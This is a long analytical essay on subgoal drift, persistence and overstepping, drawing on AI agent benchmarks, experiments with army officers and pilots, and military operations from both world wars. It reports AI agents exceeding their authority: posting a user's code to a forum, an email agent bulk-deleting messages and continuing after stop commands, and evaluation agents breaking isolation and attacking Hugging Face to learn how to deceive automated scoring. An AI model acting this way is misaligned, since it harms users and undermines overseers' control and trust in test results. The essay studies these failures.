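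In one benchmark task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code will not compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but on the way it posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. This is overstepping, and it could happen even if nothing had changed since the user made the request. Overstepping means acting without permission, so it differs from subgoal drift, in which a task no longer serves its purpose. The vehicles that hold the bridge until 06:00 do exactly what their orders permit, so they would not count as overstepping on this benchmark. A vehicle commander who disobeyed orders and drove to the ford in time to cover the column would count as overstepping, even though this would serve the purpose better.

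The two failures overlap when an unauthorised action also defeats the purpose. Mining the river road would be an example if the vehicles had no authority to lay mines. The failures may also share some causes. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures than under planted malicious instructions (23.5 against 17.6 per cent). More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1 per cent included an unauthorised action, so completion did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority.

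Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. The difference remained after adjusting for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, but the agents themselves decided when to ask, so it does not prove that asking reduced overstepping.

The figure of 19.2 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had overstepped before and included pressures that might make them do so again. They also counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so agents may have taken others that were not counted. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the results reveal little about agents that work for days.

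*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word "drift" for much the same failure. Its 25,207 runs with 13 models mostly show agents collecting unnecessary data early in a task. An agent can do that before any condition has changed, so these results provide little evidence about how often agents pursue outdated subgoals.

### The email agent that lost an instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces her account. Yue asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Her screenshots show that at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. she told it to stop, but it continued. She could not stop it from her phone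 and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue blamed *compaction*, in which an agent shortens its record when the record grows too long. She said the large inbox triggered compaction, which removed the instruction to wait. Her explanation is plausible. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that models writing code maintain their goal by repeatedly returning to the task text instead of forming the goal once and carrying it forward. If other agents work the same way, an agent has no other copy of an instruction that is lost from its record.

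Memory may not be the whole explanation, though. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats compaction as a recognised cause of drift. But it also describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model broke down completely in some runs, with no clear link to how full the record was. Yue also had doubts. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

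This was probably not subgoal drift. Yue wanted a tidier inbox with nothing deleted against her wishes, and suggesting deletions served that purpose as well at the end as at the beginning. The size of the inbox may have caused the agent to lose an instruction, but it did not make the suggestions less useful. The agent exceeded its authority because it had lost part of its task, which is goal drift in the wider sense of the term.

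Yue's messages telling the agent to stop complicate this verdict. An agent that continues a task after its owner has cancelled it is persisting if it has received the cancellation, but the screenshots do not show whether the model had read Yue's messages before it issued each new command. Yue had also never assigned the deletions, so they never had a valid purpose.

### The evaluation agents of July 2026

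In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the exercises.

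METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a different conclusion in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examined about 1,300 transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many of the agents had faulty exercises that nobody could complete as instructed. They soon found answers that would have passed, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got them, so they set out to learn enough about the system to deceive it.

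Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, confirms in a summary with the same title that this was the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning. Other agents sought solutions to particular exercises or access to shared resources. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

This case partly fits the definition of substitution. OpenAI set the exercises to find out what its models could do, but the agents switched from trying to solve them to trying to obtain a passing score. A faked pass would have defeated the purpose of the test. However, no change in conditions had separated the exercises from their purpose. The impossible exercises were impossible from the start, so a passing score had always been a flawed goal, like the rats' tails in Hanoi.

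"Overstepping in order to cheat a test" describes the incident better than subgoal drift does. These agents already knew that they were going beyond their assignment. The correct response was to report that the exercise could not be done, which required no further information about its purpose. An agent did learn that its exercise was impossible only after starting it, so one could count this discovery as a changed condition and call the result substitution. Even then, the remedy would differ from the one for the bridge, where the vehicles needed news about the column.

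The agents' plan included learning how to deceive a check that they feared, which could not have helped them because OpenAI had never implemented it. This step was a mistake from the beginning. If OpenAI had used such a check at first and then removed it, and the agents had kept trying to defeat it, that would have been persistence. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group, which suggests how far a shared subgoal can displace each agent's assigned task.

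METR's findings about the agents' motives have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered one week of activity. They could not read all the transcripts themselves and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though METR reports no undisclosed removals that mattered to its conclusions. An agent's written reasoning is also only partial evidence of why it acted.

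### What incident reports cannot show

People file incident reports, like complaints, after they notice damage, so collections of these reports are likely to miss persistence in particular. The collections also do not show how common any failure is, because they do not record how many similar tasks went well.

Many reports also rest on a single account. *Incident 1542* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry on the email agent, describes what the agent "reportedly" did and attributes the explanation to Yue. Without a way to rerun the task with the lost instruction restored, nobody can tell whether the agent would have waited. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate what motives led to the most serious ones, and what training and conditions of use produced those motives. Such investigations would make it much easier to distinguish subgoal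 drift from overstepping, cheating and simple error.

No public record appears to document subgoal drift in a fielded military system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reviews 240 documented testing practices, but illustrates the risks of AI agents with five scenarios rather than cases from operations. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because armed forces keep many details of their operations secret and the United States announced its Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, only in June 2026. Investigators might also fail to recognise a case, because there is no accepted way to tell drift from useful initiative. The review concludes that some of the necessary evidence can come only from use, and recommends that armed forces monitor agents for goal drift after fielding them and set conditions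 under which earlier test results expire.

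## Experiments with army officers and pilots

Reports of AI agents going wrong rarely establish what information the agent had at the time. In experiments with people, researchers can control what each participant hears and ask them to reason aloud. Army officers carry out a purpose set by someone else, while pilots usually share the purpose of their flight, so studying both groups helps to distinguish not knowing a purpose from failing to act on it.

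### Surprise reports for sixteen company commanders

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes Lawrence Shattuck's exercise with four US Army battalions, which tested whether officers could work out what their commander wanted once the written plan no longer fitted the situation. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week writing their own orders and briefed them back. They believed they were practising writing orders.

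An investigator read all the orders and wrote two surprise reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company finished its mission more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response to either report.

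The battalion commanders first explained how they expected their companies to respond. The company commanders then received the reports and reasoned aloud on video. Each battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched these expectations. The 16 company commanders responded to two reports each, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses (53 per cent) matched.

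Shattuck and Woods also give a stricter count that leaves out six of the 17. In three of these, the company commander stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because they had misread the information. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". This leaves 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

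The officers who stayed put by mistake were in the correct positions on the map, but the same misreading could have left them in the wrong positions if the right response had been to move. An observer therefore needs to know the reasoning behind a decision.

### What the officers did differently

Officers who matched their commander's intent began by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful officers generally did not mention the statement of intent.

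They failed in several other ways. One ordered a move that the company had no time to complete, and the enemy would have struck its flank on the way. A few would not act until they had more information. Others heard what enemy units were doing but did not take it into account. Some battalion and company commanders also disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay".

The officers who behaved most like the vehicles at the bridge kept to their assigned mission when a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield endangered the battalion's larger aim. This is persistence, but unlike the vehicles, these officers had been told about the event and had a written statement of the purpose.

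Shattuck and Woods connect this behaviour with two types of error that Woods and colleagues identified in nuclear power plants in 1987. In the first, operators keep following a rule by rote after circumstances have changed. In the second, they adapt without the knowledge or guidance they need to reach the goal. These errors closely resemble persistence and substitution, which suggests that neither is limited to armies.

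The orders may have encouraged rigidity. Doctrine called for a statement of the result, but the army taught commanders to include the method as well, and in this exercise the method was often very specific. A detailed method describes one way to reach the result and doesn't help a subordinate when something unforeseen blocks it.

### What the 34 per cent measures

If the 32 responses were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 52 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because each officer gave two responses and four officers shared each commander. The stricter count also only changes matches to mismatches.

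The remaining 66 per cent is not a rate of subgoal drift, because it includes poor tactics and excessive caution, and Shattuck and Woods do not report how many officers made each kind of error. A match meant doing what one battalion commander expected, so an officer with a better idea could count as a mismatch. The commanders also had a stake in the result, since a mismatch might mean they had explained themselves badly. Former battalion commanders watched the videos as neutral observers, but they provided commentary, not a second set of scores.

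Every group had a statement of intent, so the exercise can't show how much the statements helped. The exercise also didn't involve combat, which would have added fear and fatigue but might have let an officer radio for clarification. The evidence best supports the limited conclusion that officers can receive both a purpose and the news that should change their plan, and still fail to connect them. Shattuck later proposed the exercise as a training method, and *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) reports a test of a similar tool with 166 soldiers.

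### Pilots who fly on into bad weather

Aviation psychologists study a related failure called *plan continuation error*. *The Psychological Mechanisms of Pilots' Plan Continuation Errors* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as failing to revise a flight plan despite growing evidence that it has become unsafe. In the usual case, a pilot flying under visual flight rules, which require enough visibility to fly by sight, continues into cloud or fog. Reaching the planned airport is a subgoal, and arriving safely is part of the higher purpose. As the weather worsens, the subgoal begins to conflict with that purpose, even though the pilot already understands why safety matters.

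Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, put 32 pilots from a university training programme in a flight simulator. None was qualified to fly by instruments alone. They flew a route of about 85 nautical miles, and after 45 minutes the visibility fell from five miles to two and the cloud base from 5,000 feet to 1,500, below the minimum for visual flight. The pilots had five minutes to decide whether to divert, and 22 (69 per cent) flew on.

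The pilots who continued overestimated the visibility by 1.4 nautical miles on average, while those who diverted had an average error of zero. Those who continued also rated their own skill and judgement higher, at 4.64 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale, although the two groups had similar experience. Many pilots may therefore have flown on because they did not realise that conditions had fallen below the minimum. However, they gave their estimates after the flight, so some may have remembered the visibility as better because that justified their decision.

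Misjudged weather cannot explain every case. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron had pilots fly to an airport where fog or cloud made a safe landing impossible, although they could return to the safer airport they had left. All seven pilots who flew without help kept trying to land. Four crashed, and three landed by luck when the runway appeared between fog banks. Afterwards, all seven admitted that the decision had been wrong and dangerous.

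Another twelve pilots received help after they had circled the airport at least twice. For a few seconds, an operator blanked the navigation display they were concentrating on and showed short warnings in its place. The operator then advised them on the central display to fly back. Nine did so. Of the other three, two said they had flown badly on purpose to test the simulator. The third, who crashed after five circuits, had become obsessed with landing and noticed none of the warnings.

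This supports the explanation in *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity*, which attributes such behaviour to stress that impairs a person's ability to shift attention. But the twelve pilots also received explicit advice to turn back, and no group received that advice and kept the display. The whole intervention therefore probably worked, but the experiment doesn't show how much the blank screen contributed. The wording of the advice also mattered, since pilots ignored an early version that read "Don't land" because they took it for a fault in the simulator.

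Long experience does not prevent the error. *Une approche neuroscientifique* presents a simulator study in which airline pilots with an average of 8,900 flying hours approached Hamburg in conditions that made landing impossible. Half of them persisted with the landing.

### Sunk effort, habit and deference

A pilot who has nearly arrived has invested more time and fuel in the flight, which could make turning back harder. *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making* (2024) tested this with 36 licensed pilots, who each flew two simulated flights. They broke visual flight rules in 42 per cent of the flights. In a coastal scenario, pilots who had flown further were more likely to continue into bad weather.

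In an earlier experiment, however, Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) had pilots meet bad weather either early or late in a flight. Those who met it early flew further into it before diverting, and judged the conditions more favourably. If sunk effort were the main cause, the pilots who met the weather late should have flown further. Sunk effort probably contributes in some situations, but the evidence does not support it as a general explanation.

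Findings about expertise also conflict. In the 2002 experiment, pilots with more experience diverted sooner. In the 2024 study, the pilots who continued tended to be better qualified, and in an experiment by Wiggins with 20 pilots, those who made better use of cues were more likely to continue as planned. A skilled pilot may be able to fly safely through weather that a novice should avoid, so continuing isn't always an error.

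The effect of habit is harder to isolate. Airline pilots are supposed to break off a landing and go around if the aircraft's speed, height or path is well off target. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they do not go around in 97 per cent of these unstable approaches. Accidents are rare, so nearly all of those landings must end safely, and pilots may learn that continuing works. However, The Conversation's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach* reports that one in ten go-arounds has a hazardous outcome, so the 97 per cent cannot be treated as the share of bad decisions.

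The same article, by one of the researchers, describes an experiment on deference. Student pilots near the end of their training decided whether to land in situations of varying risk, first alone and then as first officer to an Air France captain. The captain, who was working with the researchers, introduced himself with an invented story about a risky landing he had completed successfully. The students' likelihood of landing then rose by 19 per cent in moderately risky situations and 15 per cent in highly risky ones.

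In moderately risky situations, the rise came before the students knew the captain's choice, which suggests that they wanted to impress him. In highly risky situations, it came only after they heard that he would land, so they may have been reluctant to oppose him. Every student first decided alone, so practice could account for part of the change. Deference helped when the captain was right. In extremely risky situations, where he chose to go around, students landed 8 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when deciding alone.

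### When a route no longer matches what someone wanted

Pilots often have to notice for themselves that a plan has gone bad. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) proposes a system that prompts people to reconsider. A person sends a robot across a map and chooses how to balance speed, stealth and fuel use. If the person asks for stealth and an enemy then moves towards the route, the robot can still follow it, but the route is no longer stealthy.

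The robot keeps calculating alternative routes and offers one at regular intervals, when the current route no longer matches the chosen balance, or when the alternative passes obstacles on a different side. The person can also stop the robot at any time. Despite its title, the paper contains no data on when people replan. It proposes these four triggers and describes a planned user study.

The follow-up, Shaikh and Goodrich's *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, showed 50 online participants images of a simulated robot after one of the three automatic triggers had stopped it. Participants rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked for advice and how likely they were to recommend changing its route. Their answers can show which prompts people welcome, but not when people would have noticed a problem themselves, because every image showed the robot already stopped and displayed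 an alternative.

The early system detected mismatches by comparing the relative importance a person gave each goal with the route's relative scores on those goals. Shaikh and Goodrich show in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* that this can raise a false alarm when conditions improve. Suppose a person gives speed an importance of 0.9 and stealth 0.1, and the route scores exactly that. If the enemies leave, the route's stealth score might rise to 0.7 while its speed score stays at 0.9. The route is now better, but the similarity score falls from 1 to about 0.85 because the proportions have changed. The replacement measures how far the person would have to lower their requirements before the route met them, which is zero in this example. Its rankings of routes correlated with the average rankings of 50 people.

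This approach could catch a problem that Tewari's model of plan repair misses, because it compares the route with a stored record of what the person wanted even when no step has failed. But the destination stays fixed, so a robot on its way to the bridge could detect that its route had become dangerous, but not that nobody needed it there any more.

### Human causes and machine causes

Most of the people in these experiments had access to both the purpose and the news. Shattuck's officers had them in writing, and the pilots in the fog knew they wanted to land safely. They failed because they misread the situation, focused on only one task or deferred to someone else, and perhaps because of habit or the effort they had already spent. The vehicles at the bridge had neither the reason for their order nor the news about the ford. A planning program that stores only a list of steps also has no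 record of their purpose.

The remedies therefore differ for pilots and programs. Reminding a pilot that safety matters adds little, and blanking a display would not give the vehicles the column's new location. A program that receives accurate information and the purpose in a form it can use may switch immediately, because it is not influenced by concern for its reputation or a captain's opinion.

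Language-model agents fall between these cases. Some of the investment agents that Arike and colleagues tested persisted even though their instructions stated the purpose, and more so after a longer profit phase. This resembles habit or sunk effort in people, but the cause may differ, and gpt-oss-120B showed almost no sunk-cost effect. The readiness to comply that Tomašev and colleagues describe resembles deference, though it need not involve fear of a superior.

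An experimenter could separate these causes, in agents or in people, by independently varying whether subjects know the purpose of a subgoal and whether they learn that conditions have changed. If subjects persist with the subgoal only when they lack one of these facts, better information should help. If they persist when they have both, the problem lies in how they use them.

The human percentages do not carry over to machines because they depend on the participants' training, stress and rank, and on a simulator in which nobody can die. Shattuck's procedure transfers more easily. A person could give an AI agent an order with its purpose, write down how they would want it to respond to a surprise report, and compare that with its actual response. The agent's written reasoning could help to identify coincidental matches, as the videos did for the officers.

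## Four military operations in which an objective and its purpose came apart

Nobody controls what each participant knows in a war, as researchers do in an exercise, but armies and navies keep dated orders and dispatches. Historians can sometimes use these to establish, to the hour, who knew that a plan had lost its purpose. Four operations from the two world wars resemble subgoal drift. The landing on Peleliu in September 1944 is a well-known example of persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing a subgoal after the reason for it has gone, though the dispatches make the case less clear than its reputation suggests. Six months earlier, American commanders cancelled a similar landing at Kavieng before it took place. General Alexander von Kluck's advance across the Marne in 1914 shows substitution, a local change of plan that harms the larger plan. At Leyte Gulf in October 1944, one order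 contained two purposes, and an admiral had to choose between them.

### Peleliu, September 1944

In the summer of 1944, American forces were approaching the Philippines from two sides. General Douglas MacArthur was advancing from New Guinea and planned to land on Mindanao, in the south, on 15 November and on Leyte, further north, on 20 December. Admiral Chester Nimitz was advancing across the central Pacific. The Japanese held the Palau Islands, about 500 miles east of Mindanao and on MacArthur's right flank.

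*Strategic Situation*, part of the U.S. Marine Corps' official history, quotes Nimitz's later explanation that he attacked the Palaus to remove a threat to MacArthur's flank and to gain a base for supporting MacArthur in the southern Philippines. The subgoal was to capture Peleliu, which had a good airfield, and neighbouring Angaur on 15 September. Landings on Yap and Ulithi, to the north-east, would follow on 5 October.

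In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who directed both commanders from Washington, asked whether they could speed up the war by skipping some objectives, including the Palaus. MacArthur and Nimitz said no. Admiral William Halsey, whose Third Fleet would cover the landing, was the only senior commander to say yes. According to *STALEMATE II and the Philippines Campaign*, an appendix to the Marine Corps' study of the battle, he accepted that the Palaus were a threat but thought the gains from taking them would not justify the losses. The threat was also smaller than it looked on a map. *The Palaus and Morotai*, from the US Army's official history, records that planners expected few Japanese aircraft to be left in the islands by mid-September and thought American planes could easily deal with them.

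In early September, Halsey's carriers raided the Philippines to prepare for the landings and met surprisingly little resistance. Between 12 and 14 September they flew 2,400 sorties, claimed to have destroyed about 200 Japanese aircraft and lost nine of their own. On the second day, Halsey recommended cancelling the whole Palau operation and giving its troops to MacArthur for an early landing on Leyte. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Command Summary of Fleet Admiral Chester W. Nimitz, USN* reproduces the dispatches that followed. The times below are in Greenwich time, nine hours behind Peleliu.

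| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 September, 03:00 | Halsey tells Nimitz that the Palaus are "not now needed" |
| 13 September, 07:47 | Nimitz orders the Peleliu landing to proceed and considers dropping Yap |
| 13 September, 21:00 | Nimitz gives Halsey further reasons for taking the Palaus |
| 14 September, 01:01 | Nimitz explains his decision to Admiral Ernest King, head of the US Navy |
| 14 September, about 23:30 | The first Marines land on Peleliu |
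| 14 September, 23:59 | MacArthur's headquarters offers to land on Leyte on 20 October |
| 15 September, 02:58 | The Joint Chiefs authorise the Leyte landing |

Halsey, Nimitz, MacArthur's headquarters and the Joint Chiefs all knew about the raids before the landing, so lack of information does not explain what happened. Nimitz could have stopped the landing, and so could the Joint Chiefs, who had ordered him in March to occupy the Palaus. In their message of 13 September, the Joint Chiefs cited Halsey's recommendation but discussed only Yap and the use at Leyte of the troops assigned to Yap.

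The dispatches also contradict two common versions of the story. Nimitz explained his rationale to two admirals within a day, though Eric Niderost writes in a popular account for Warfare History Network that he never really explained it. The Joint Chiefs approved the change to the plan for the Philippines more than three hours after the first Marines went ashore, not before the landing, as the other version claims. MacArthur was on a cruiser keeping radio silence, and his staff had accepted the change in his name.

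Nimitz's first reason for continuing was practical. He told King that the Palau forces could not feasibly be redirected as fast as Halsey imagined. The Marines had been at sea since 4 September, and warships had been shelling Peleliu since the 12th. That effort could not be recovered, so it could not justify a landing. The decision should have depended on the consequences of turning back. Nimitz was surely right that nobody could plan an invasion of Leyte in two days, but the troops could have waited while someone planned it. He accepted this for the Yap force, which he told MacArthur was loaded for combat and could be diverted to Leyte or Iwo Jima. That force, however, had three weeks to spare and had not yet left Pearl Harbor.

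Going ahead also left fewer ships for Leyte. On 16 September, Nimitz listed eight transports and cargo ships and four destroyers that had to stay at Peleliu to take away the Marine division and its casualties.

Nimitz's second reason, he told Halsey, was that the Palaus would support advances towards Formosa (now Taiwan) and objectives further north, and he referred him to the original staff study. This reason was genuine. The Army's history also describes control of the approaches to Luzon, Formosa and the Chinese coast as a major aim of the operation. The advance on Formosa never took place, because the Joint Chiefs chose Luzon in October, but Nimitz could not have known that in September.

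The argument about MacArthur's flank had weakened but not disappeared. The Marine Corps Association's account of the battle quotes the historian Joseph Alexander, who describes a danger to MacArthur's advance from New Guinea to Mindanao. Ships bound for Leyte would also have the Palaus to their east, so the new destination did not remove the danger. The collapse of Japanese air power reduced it far more. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Background*, which opens the same study as the appendix on Halsey, says that whether MacArthur could have succeeded with the Palaus in Japanese hands is a matter for speculation, but that MacArthur, Nimitz and the Joint Chiefs did not think he could when they planned the operation.

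General William Rupertus, who commanded the Marine division, had predicted a fight of about four days. It lasted until 27 November. The Americans suffered about 9,600 casualties on Peleliu, Angaur and a smaller island nearby, including 1,656 dead. The Japanese lost about 10,900 men, nearly all killed. On the second day of the battle, Halsey ordered the capture of Ulithi, using the only regiment left in reserve. It landed unopposed, and Ulithi became a major naval base.

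Persistence may also have occurred on a smaller scale within the battle. By early October the remaining defenders held a pocket of ridges that no longer threatened American control of the island. General Roy Geiger, Rupertus's superior, repeatedly suggested replacing the exhausted Marines with an Army regiment, but Rupertus wanted to clear the pocket first and said his men would do so "very shortly". The Army took over later that month, besieged the pocket, and took nearly six more weeks to clear it.

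*Peleliu*, an article by the Naval History and Heritage Command, notes that many historians doubt the island's strategic value. The island later served as a convenient stop on the air route to the Philippines, and in 1945 a patrol plane from Peleliu found the survivors of the cruiser Indianapolis, but nobody had planned the landing for that. Peleliu is best described as partial persistence, since one reason for the landing had weakened and another still applied. Nimitz did reconsider, and within five hours he was thinking of dropping Yap. But when he explained himself to Halsey and King, he did not compare the likely losses from taking Peleliu with the remaining benefits, which weakens both explanations. If he expected a four-day battle, though, that comparison would have looked much more favorable to him than it does now.

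### Emirau, March 1944

Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, was the main Japanese base in the region north-east of Australia. The Americans intended to isolate it, partly by capturing Kavieng, a Japanese base on the neighbouring island of New Ireland. Aircraft flying to Rabaul from Truk, a large base further north, stopped at Kavieng.

By March 1944 this step mattered less. The Americans had captured Eniwetok, from which Nimitz expected to keep Truk under constant attack, and a small force had landed successfully in the Admiralty Islands, west of Kavieng. According to *Finale*, the US Army's official account of the end of the campaign, one of MacArthur's staff officers pointed out on 3 March that Rabaul and Kavieng were now much weaker than when the planning began. Two days later MacArthur proposed to skip Hansa Bay, another planned objective, and go straight to Hollandia on the New Guinea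 coast. He still wanted to take Kavieng first. Nimitz and Halsey opposed this, and Halsey suggested instead occupying Emirau, a small island about 90 miles from Kavieng.

MacArthur's chief of staff argued strongly to the Joint Chiefs that MacArthur's forces could take Kavieng without delaying anything else. On 12 March the Joint Chiefs cancelled the attack and ordered the commanders to finish isolating Rabaul and Kavieng with as few forces as possible. They also approved the move to Hollandia, which gave MacArthur the faster advance he had asked for.

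The new order reached the amphibious commander at Guadalcanal on 15 March, when ships were already loading for Kavieng. Five days later, nearly 4,000 Marines landed on Emirau and found no Japanese there. One man was injured. The first airstrip opened in May, and aircraft and torpedo boats from the island helped complete the encirclement of Rabaul.

The commanders could change this plan partly because the ships were still in harbour and Halsey already had a plan for Emirau. They had little more time than at Peleliu, since the Kavieng attack was originally set for 18 March, only three days after the new order arrived. Halsey wrote later that he only had to dust off the Emirau plan, choose a landing force and tell his subordinates to load it. He chose a single regiment that had been due to join two divisions at Kavieng, so he only had to leave troops out, which is much easier than finding new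 ones.

Emirau could also serve Kavieng's purpose, because it had room for airfields within reach of the same targets. The Joint Chiefs had stated that purpose in their order, so the commanders could compare the two islands by it. Peleliu had no complete replacement. Cancelling it would have meant giving up an airfield in the Palaus, and although Ulithi offered a better anchorage, Japanese engineers had found none of its islands suitable for an airstrip.

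While the Marines landed on Emirau, four battleships still carried out the bombardment meant to precede the cancelled invasion of Kavieng, firing more than 13,000 shells. The Japanese commander at Kavieng concluded that the invasion was about to begin and ordered his men to kill the European prisoners. They murdered at least 25 people. The Americans may have had good reasons to keep the Japanese occupied, and they could not have foreseen this order. Still, an action planned for one objective can have quite different effects after that objective has been dropped.

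### Kluck's turn before the Marne, 1914

Unlike the commander at Peleliu, Kluck replaced his objective in 1914. Germany hoped to defeat France in a few weeks, before Russia could fight at full strength in the east. Its armies on the right were to swing through Belgium, get around the French left and destroy the French forces. Kluck's First Army was on the outer edge. On 27 August General Helmuth von Moltke, the German commander-in-chief, directed it to march south-west towards the lower Seine and protect the flank of the whole force, but added that French resistance might require a turn to the south.

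Kluck changed direction on 31 August. The French had attacked the neighbouring Second Army at Guise and then withdrawn, and its commander, Karl von Bülow, asked Kluck to turn inwards and help him exploit the retreat. Kluck agreed because the French army in front of them seemed close to collapse and he could strike its open flank. His new route would take him east of Paris. He reported this first turn to Moltke, who approved it.

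The more serious departure came three days later. On the night of 2 September, Moltke sent an order announcing a plan to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. He told the First Army to follow behind the Second and guard the flank of the German armies. But Kluck was about a day's march ahead of Bülow, and he would have had to halt for perhaps two days to fall in behind, while the French escaped. He crossed the Marne instead and left one weak reserve corps and some cavalry to watch Paris.

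Kluck argued that the stated intention required him to ignore the assigned position because, as he told Moltke on 4 September, only the First Army was near enough to push the French away from Paris. Many statements of commander's intent would support him, including the Marine Corps doctrine described earlier, which also ranks the intent above the task. But in this order, the task included guarding the flank, a safeguard that the intention did not mention. It would matter only if an enemy appeared there, and Kluck did not believe that one would.

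He was wrong. General Joseph Joffre, the French commander, had been moving troops west by rail and assembling a new Sixth Army near Paris. Allied airmen reported the Germans passing east of the city. Moltke had begun to recognise the danger by the evening of 4 September, when he ordered the First and Second Armies to turn and face Paris. Kluck received the order the next morning but let most of his troops continue south that day. That afternoon, the Sixth Army ran into his reserve corps.

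Poor communications made all this worse. Moltke's headquarters in Luxembourg was more than 200 kilometres from the First Army and had no reliable telephone line to it. Wireless messages had to go through cipher clerks and crowded stations and could take most of a day. Moltke did not visit the armies on his right. Kluck complained on 4 September that nobody was telling him how the other armies stood, and he learned the full situation only when a staff officer, Richard Hentsch, reached him on the evening of the 5th. Moltke therefore wrote his order without knowing how far ahead Kluck was. Kluck set it aside because he lacked Moltke's information about the forces gathering at Paris.

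Kluck responded to the French attack with another local repair. He marched his corps back across the Marne one after another to fight the Sixth Army, and by 9 September he was close to beating it. But he had opened a gap of up to 50 kilometres between his army and Bülow's, and British and French troops were moving into it. Bülow decided to retreat, and Hentsch, using authority from Moltke, told the First Army to do the same. The battle killed or wounded well over a hundred thousand men, and Germany lost its chance of a quick victory.

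Historians disagree about how much of this Kluck caused. He and his chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, defended the advance in their memoirs. Many German officers writing after the war blamed Moltke for weakening the plan of his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, and for losing control of his armies. Others point to exhausted troops, long supply lines and the two corps Moltke had sent to East Prussia, any of which might have stopped the advance even if Kluck had not turned. Since 1999 Terence Zuber has argued that the famous plan to march around Paris was never a real war plan, which Terence Holmes and others dispute. If Zuber is right, Kluck abandoned much less by turning in August than he does in the usual account. The crossing of the Marne is the stronger example of substitution, because Kluck was then under orders to guard the flank.

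### Leyte Gulf, October 1944

MacArthur's troops landed on Leyte on 20 October 1944, and the Japanese navy sent nearly all its remaining ships to stop them. Two American fleets protected the landing. The Seventh Fleet, under Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, escorted the troops and answered to MacArthur. Halsey's much stronger Third Fleet answered to Nimitz, and no commander in the Pacific had authority over both fleets.

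Nimitz ordered Halsey to cover and support the forces at Leyte, but added that if Halsey had or could create a chance to destroy a major part of the enemy fleet, this would become his primary task. Halsey's own order for the Palau operation had contained almost the same sentence, which the U.S. Marine Corps history calls a radical departure from accepted doctrine for landings. In a 13 September dispatch printed in his command summary, Nimitz had also told MacArthur that he wanted the carriers to be able to attack Japanese ships and aircraft wherever they found them. He promised in the same dispatch that the carriers would continue to cover MacArthur's operations. Nimitz apparently did not expect the two aims to conflict.

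The Battle of the Philippine Sea in June probably influenced the wording. Admiral Raymond Spruance had kept his carriers close to the landing on Saipan instead of going out to meet the Japanese fleet, and critics complained that he had let most of its carriers escape.

On 24 October, Halsey's aircraft attacked a force of battleships and cruisers under Admiral Takeo Kurita, heading for San Bernardino Strait, north of Leyte. They sank one of its largest battleships, and Kurita turned back. Late that afternoon, search planes found four Japanese carriers to the north. Halsey pursued them with all three of his available carrier groups and all six of his fast battleships, leaving no ships at the strait.

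By then Kurita had turned round again. American night-flying aircraft reported that he was heading for the strait and that the strait's navigation lights were on. Admiral Willis Lee, who commanded the battleships, warned Halsey that the carriers were probably a decoy. Halsey kept going, although his situation had changed twice and he knew about both changes.

Kinkaid and Nimitz did not know that the strait was unguarded. That afternoon Halsey had sent his commanders a plan in which four battleships and their escorts "will be formed" into a separate group called Task Force 34. Kinkaid and Nimitz also read the message, and both assumed he had formed the group and left it behind, when he had only announced what he might do. Kinkaid did not ask whether the battleships were guarding the strait until after four the next morning, and he got his answer around the time Kurita's ships came into view.

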